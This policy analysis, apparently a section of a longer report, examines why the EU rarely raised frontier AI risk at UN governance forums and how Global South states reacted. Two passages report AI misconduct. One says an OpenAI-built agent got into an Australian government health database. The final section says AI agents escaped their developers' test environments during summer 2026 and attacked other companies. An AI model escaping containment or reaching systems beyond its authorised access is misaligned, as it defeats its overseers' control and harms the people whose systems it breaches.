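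The list of signatories published by the President of Finland includes five G77 members: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Three are rich, so Kenya and South Africa are better evidence that a developing country can support mandatory testing of frontier models. Sierra Leone, which is much poorer than either, is on the Dutch government's list of signatories to the Paris Call.

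Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria are missing from the Call's first list. They may have disagreed with it, not been asked in time, or been unwilling to endorse a text others had written. India's absence matters most because it co-chaired one AI summit, hosted another and has the largest population of any state. A UN institution that India opposed would struggle to claim that it represented the South.

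Earlier involvement might make governments readier to sign, but it evidently doesn't determine whether they do. Kenya was the only African founding member of the network of testing institutes, and France brought it into the G7's talks at Evian that summer, according to Brookings. But India and Brazil were also partners at Evian, and South Africa signed the Call without having endorsed either the Bletchley or the Seoul text.

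### Competition for time and money

The simplest way frontier risk could lose the EU support from Southern states is by taking up time. The Global Dialogue is short, and time spent on testing methods leaves less for computing power. The G77 has stated its objection as a condition that negotiators could meet: discussions of accountability and oversight "can only be meaningful" alongside concrete efforts to close technological divides, including technology transfer on preferential terms.

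Help with safety testing could be part of what Southern states get in return for supporting work on frontier risk, since most countries lack the expertise and equipment to test a model. Uganda's delegate told the Panel in June that developing countries don't have the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. Britain's delegate wanted capacity-building to cover evaluation methods and shared tools as well as infrastructure. The Call also asks governments to ensure that countries "across all regions" have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.

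Researchers had already proposed versions of this. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) lists shared scientific and safety capacity for frontier models as the first outcome in a proposed UN roadmap, with a testing framework that the Panel would help develop. Costa Rica proposed in Geneva that countries reach a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). This would add shared terms, comparable risk categories and consistent documentation to Costa Rica's ideas on incident reporting and multilingual tests. Chatham House expects common evaluation methods to help developers in poorer countries too, because they could prove compliance in several markets without paying for certification in each.

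These proposals address only part of the objection. A laboratory that can test an American model doesn't give a Ugandan farmer a forecast or a student a tutor, and the G77 asks for computing power far more often than for evaluation kits. The Call's signatories also named no sum of money, and developing countries have learned in other UN negotiations to discount promises of access that have no budget.

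In 2024 the EU objected to a global AI fund in the Digital Compact. Two years later the South Centre was still asking for the fund, and Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, endorsed one in the General Assembly. If the EU has lost goodwill among Southern states over AI, its objection to the fund is a more likely cause than anything it has said about frontier models.

### Rules that keep latecomers out

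Companies that already have powerful models can cope with strict tests before release, but a newcomer with less money may not be able to. Governments that haven't yet built a national model may suspect that the leaders in AI want to keep others out. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, had this in mind when he warned the Security Council about gatekeeping. India's talk of each nation's right to its own models suggests the same concern, as does the Arab Group's insistence in June on states' "sovereign right" to set their own AI policies.

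Europeans can reply that rules like Article 55 apply to very few companies. A start-up in Lagos that builds a medical service on somebody else's model has no duties under that article. For now this is a good answer for most of the South, but it is less good for India, which wants to train large models. An Indian model could cross the AI Act's threshold while remaining well behind the leading models.

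Open models are the harder case. Chatham House points out that countries without their own systems mostly choose between closed American models and Chinese ones that anyone can download and adapt. Open models are cheaper to adapt and easier to run domestically, but the Panel found that their developers have almost no means of preventing misuse after release. A strict rule against releasing dangerous models would therefore most restrict the kind that poorer countries can best afford. The Paris Call's signatories want to limit the danger and keep the benefits, but they don't explain how to do both.

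This is the most serious of the possible drawbacks because the interests conflict, and better phrasing wouldn't change that. A diplomat could reduce the conflict by proposing duties that apply only above a high threshold and guaranteeing poorer countries access to models that pass. Dar's speech suggests that some countries might accept such an offer, since he took the case for slowing frontier AI seriously and wanted human control over AI, as Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) also reported.

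### Norms made elsewhere

Frontier risk entered diplomacy through summits whose hosts chose the guests, and almost no Southern states took part in the more practical sessions. Governments that remember this may associate "frontier safety" with exclusion. Morocco's delegate warned in June that without common action the rules would come from "closed circles". Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that every state should have a chance to shape the rules for a technology that affects them all. In 2025 Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, had spoken to the Security Council of "digital colonialism", according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

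All of these complaints concern who makes the rules, and none is an argument against having them. allAfrica's *Somali President Urges Global AI Regulations At UN Security Council Debate* reports that Mohamud used the same speech to demand urgent international regulation. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attacked technology companies for running a race with "no ethical boundaries" and for bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. If Southern leaders see it this way, the EU would offend them more by reserving frontier risk for the G7 than by raising it at the UN.

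Southern civil society has also asked for firmer limits. In April 2026, five digital-rights groups, including Colombia's Fundación Karisma and Nigeria's Paradigm Initiative, joined Global Partners Digital's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance Joint Submission* (2026), which put "red lines" for unacceptable uses of AI first. Its main examples were mass surveillance and discriminatory automated decisions, which are closer to the EU's rights agenda than to Article 55. But governments that share the groups' support for prohibitions would need little persuading that some AI should stay off the market.

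### An opening for China

China has courted developing countries with capacity-building since its 2024 resolution. It runs a Group of Friends on the subject at the UN, where China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has said that AI must not become "a game of the rich countries". It has also set up its own international AI organisation. At its AI conference in July 2026, the Chinese government again wanted capacity-building to be prominent in global governance, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). If Europeans come to the UN with warnings while China offers training places and free models, China will probably be more popular with developing countries.

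China is already winning some of this competition. Geo News reports that Dar backed a China-led initiative for cooperation on AI. EU diplomats had barely mentioned frontier models at the UN until that month, so talking about them can hardly have driven Pakistan towards China. If the EU's three years of restraint were meant to prevent this, they didn't succeed.

EU speakers have offered capacity-building in many of their UN statements, and they could have added a paragraph on testing without withdrawing that offer. Southern ministries will care more about what the EU can fund and share than about how much of its speeches it devotes to risk. China would find it hard to portray concern about severe risk as a purely Western obsession, because it signed the Bletchley declaration and asks for development and security to be given equal weight.

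### Visible costs so far

A lack of damage to the EU's relations with Southern states may only reflect how seldom it has pressed frontier risk at the UN. Any damage could appear in votes, sponsorship, wording or public criticism.

The General Assembly adopted the 2024 and 2025 texts without a vote, so Southern states never voted down frontier-risk language. They also did not oppose the Panel's members as a bloc in February 2026, when the G77 welcomed the proposed list. No Southern government is publicly known to have withheld sponsorship because of a passage on severe risk, but no European government had circulated a resolution with such a passage.

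One change in wording may reflect G77 pressure. The elements paper of 28 February 2025 still included early warnings. The G77 then sent its last comments before the first draft, asking that both new bodies keep their focus on sustainable development. It also wanted a plenary of government representatives to head the Panel, with independent scientists in working groups below. The facilitators' next draft did not include early warnings.

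That sequence is consistent with Southern pressure having weakened the text, but doesn't prove it. A focus on development doesn't rule out warnings, and other governments wanted a modest panel for their own reasons. The proposed plenary would have threatened frank findings on frontier risk more, since diplomats could have softened what the scientists wrote. Negotiators dropped it. The EU, which put scientific independence first, did disagree with the G77 on this important point, and its preference prevailed.

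The clearest public criticism came in September 2026 from Pakistan and Nigeria, two and three days after European and other leaders launched the Call for Control. Neither government mentions the EU or the Call in the remarks that Jahangir and Hendrix quote. Jahangir and Hendrix also list a declaration on multilateralism that Brazil, India, Kenya and Barbados signed with the EU that week. This suggests that von der Leyen's signature on the Call had not damaged relations in general, though the declaration wasn't about AI.

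### What silence could cost Southern states

A risk that crosses borders matters to Southern states whether or not their governments have asked about it. Bengio told the Security Council in September that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, Xinhua reported. He had given the Assembly one reason in June, when he said that the most advanced systems now let non-experts launch cyberattacks on software used all over the world. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent built abroad by OpenAI had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

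Whether poor countries would suffer most depends on the type of danger. A state with few digital services has less for hackers to break, although its software is often old and rarely updated quickly. An engineered disease would hit poor countries harder, because weak health systems offer little protection and vaccines tend to reach rich countries first. Loss of control over AI is too uncertain to say with confidence who would be hit hardest.

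These arguments don't oblige Southern governments to give frontier risk priority. A health minister with patients to treat this year may reasonably care more about a diagnostic tool than about a model that might cause a disaster in another country. But the arguments do weaken the idea that Europeans who raise frontier risk are voicing a concern only rich countries have. The Geneva talks are further evidence against that idea, since participants acknowledged a growing gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

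### Other explanations for the EU's restraint

Fear of offending Southern states is also hard to reconcile with the EU's behavior on other subjects. It opposed the AI fund, resisted "centralized multilateral structures" and defended the place of non-governmental groups, although many developing countries wanted the money and a stronger role for governments. It presses human rights at nearly every meeting, while the Arab Group wants AI frameworks to take account of each state's cultural and national values. The EU accepts friction with Southern states when it cares enough about a subject. It may have used up its goodwill on those disputes and had none left for frontier risk, but that would still mean it had ranked frontier risk below them.

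The need for 27 governments to agree explains some of the vagueness. On the first published lists, only nine member states had signed either of the autumn's two texts, and any of the other eighteen could object to similar wording in a joint statement. Seven member states also spoke for themselves at the June briefing, which allows a partial check of this explanation. Estonia's delegate described AI in public services, Poland's and Italy's stressed human rights, and Luxembourg's asked about children. Latvia's asked which risks were most urgent and which would matter most in the long term, and raised threats to information integrity and the loss of cognitive skills. Poland's asked which risks were "most acute and underappreciated", but neither of these two delegates mentioned loss of control.

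The other two, France and Romania, came closer to the subject. France's delegate urged the scientists not to be afraid of "sounding the warning bell". Romania's called preventing AI from becoming autonomous a good objective, but thought protecting the truth was more important. None of the seven asked about tests or incident reports for the most advanced models. So even when they didn't need 26 partners to agree, these governments said much the same as the joint statement. Disagreement within the EU seems to have mattered less than a shared lack of interest, at least among the diplomats who follow AI in New York.

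Competitiveness explains the tone of some speeches better than it explains the restraint as a whole. The EU's turn to investment was obvious by the Paris summit of February 2025, and the amendment that eased its digital rules took effect in July 2026, when Roberto Viola was speaking in Geneva about Europe's computing centres. But EU diplomats had already left frontier risk out of their statements in December 2023 and throughout 2024. Von der Leyen still signed the Call in September 2026, two months after the rules were eased. President Macron wanted the capacity to audit models, China Daily reports, but he also said in his General Assembly speech that month that France meant to compete in the race to build them.

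The timing also limits how much of the EU's restraint American hostility can explain. In 2024 the United States had its own reporting rules for frontier models and led the Assembly's first AI resolution, so the EU had a sympathetic partner and still didn't raise the subject. The explanation is stronger from 2025, when Washington was attacking both UN governance of AI and the EU's digital laws, and it may account for how rarely EU speakers mentioned Article 55 in New York. It can't account for caution about the Panel and the Dialogue after February 2026, because the Americans had by then rejected both. In September President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. The leaders of eight EU states had signed the Call by then.

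A preference for smaller forums fits the record of 2023 and 2024 well. European governments endorsed detailed language at Bletchley and Seoul and helped found the network of testing institutes, while their diplomats in New York discussed rights. An official could have defended that as a sensible division of labour, in which countries able to do the technical work did it together and discussed principles with everyone else. The defence weakens after February 2025, because the Paris and New Delhi texts had no frontier-risk language. At Evian in June 2026, G7 leaders discussed sharing information on incidents, but the statement that France's delegate reported to the Assembly a few days later was about protecting children online. So for about eighteen months, the EU said little about severe risks in the smaller forums either.

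The explanation that fits the whole period is that the EU treated human rights as its natural subject at the UN. EU statements led with human rights before the AI Act had a tier for systemic risk, and continued to do so after the Commission began to enforce it. Member states repeated the theme when they spoke alone. Outsiders cannot tell whether diplomats chose it because they thought the EU's position was strongest there, or because the text already existed and every capital had approved it. Much of it may have been routine, since an official drafting a three-minute statement has little reason to add a new and technical subject that nobody has asked for.

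That also helps to explain why the change came from presidents and prime ministers, and when it did. Southern positions were much the same in September 2026 as in June, American opposition had not softened, and the EU still needed all 27 governments to agree to a joint statement. But over the summer AI agents had escaped from their developers' test environments and attacked other companies, and European leaders had begun to treat loss of control as a current problem. Once they did, Kenya and South Africa were willing to sign with them. If fear of how Southern states would react had been the main obstacle, one summer's incidents should not have been enough to remove it.
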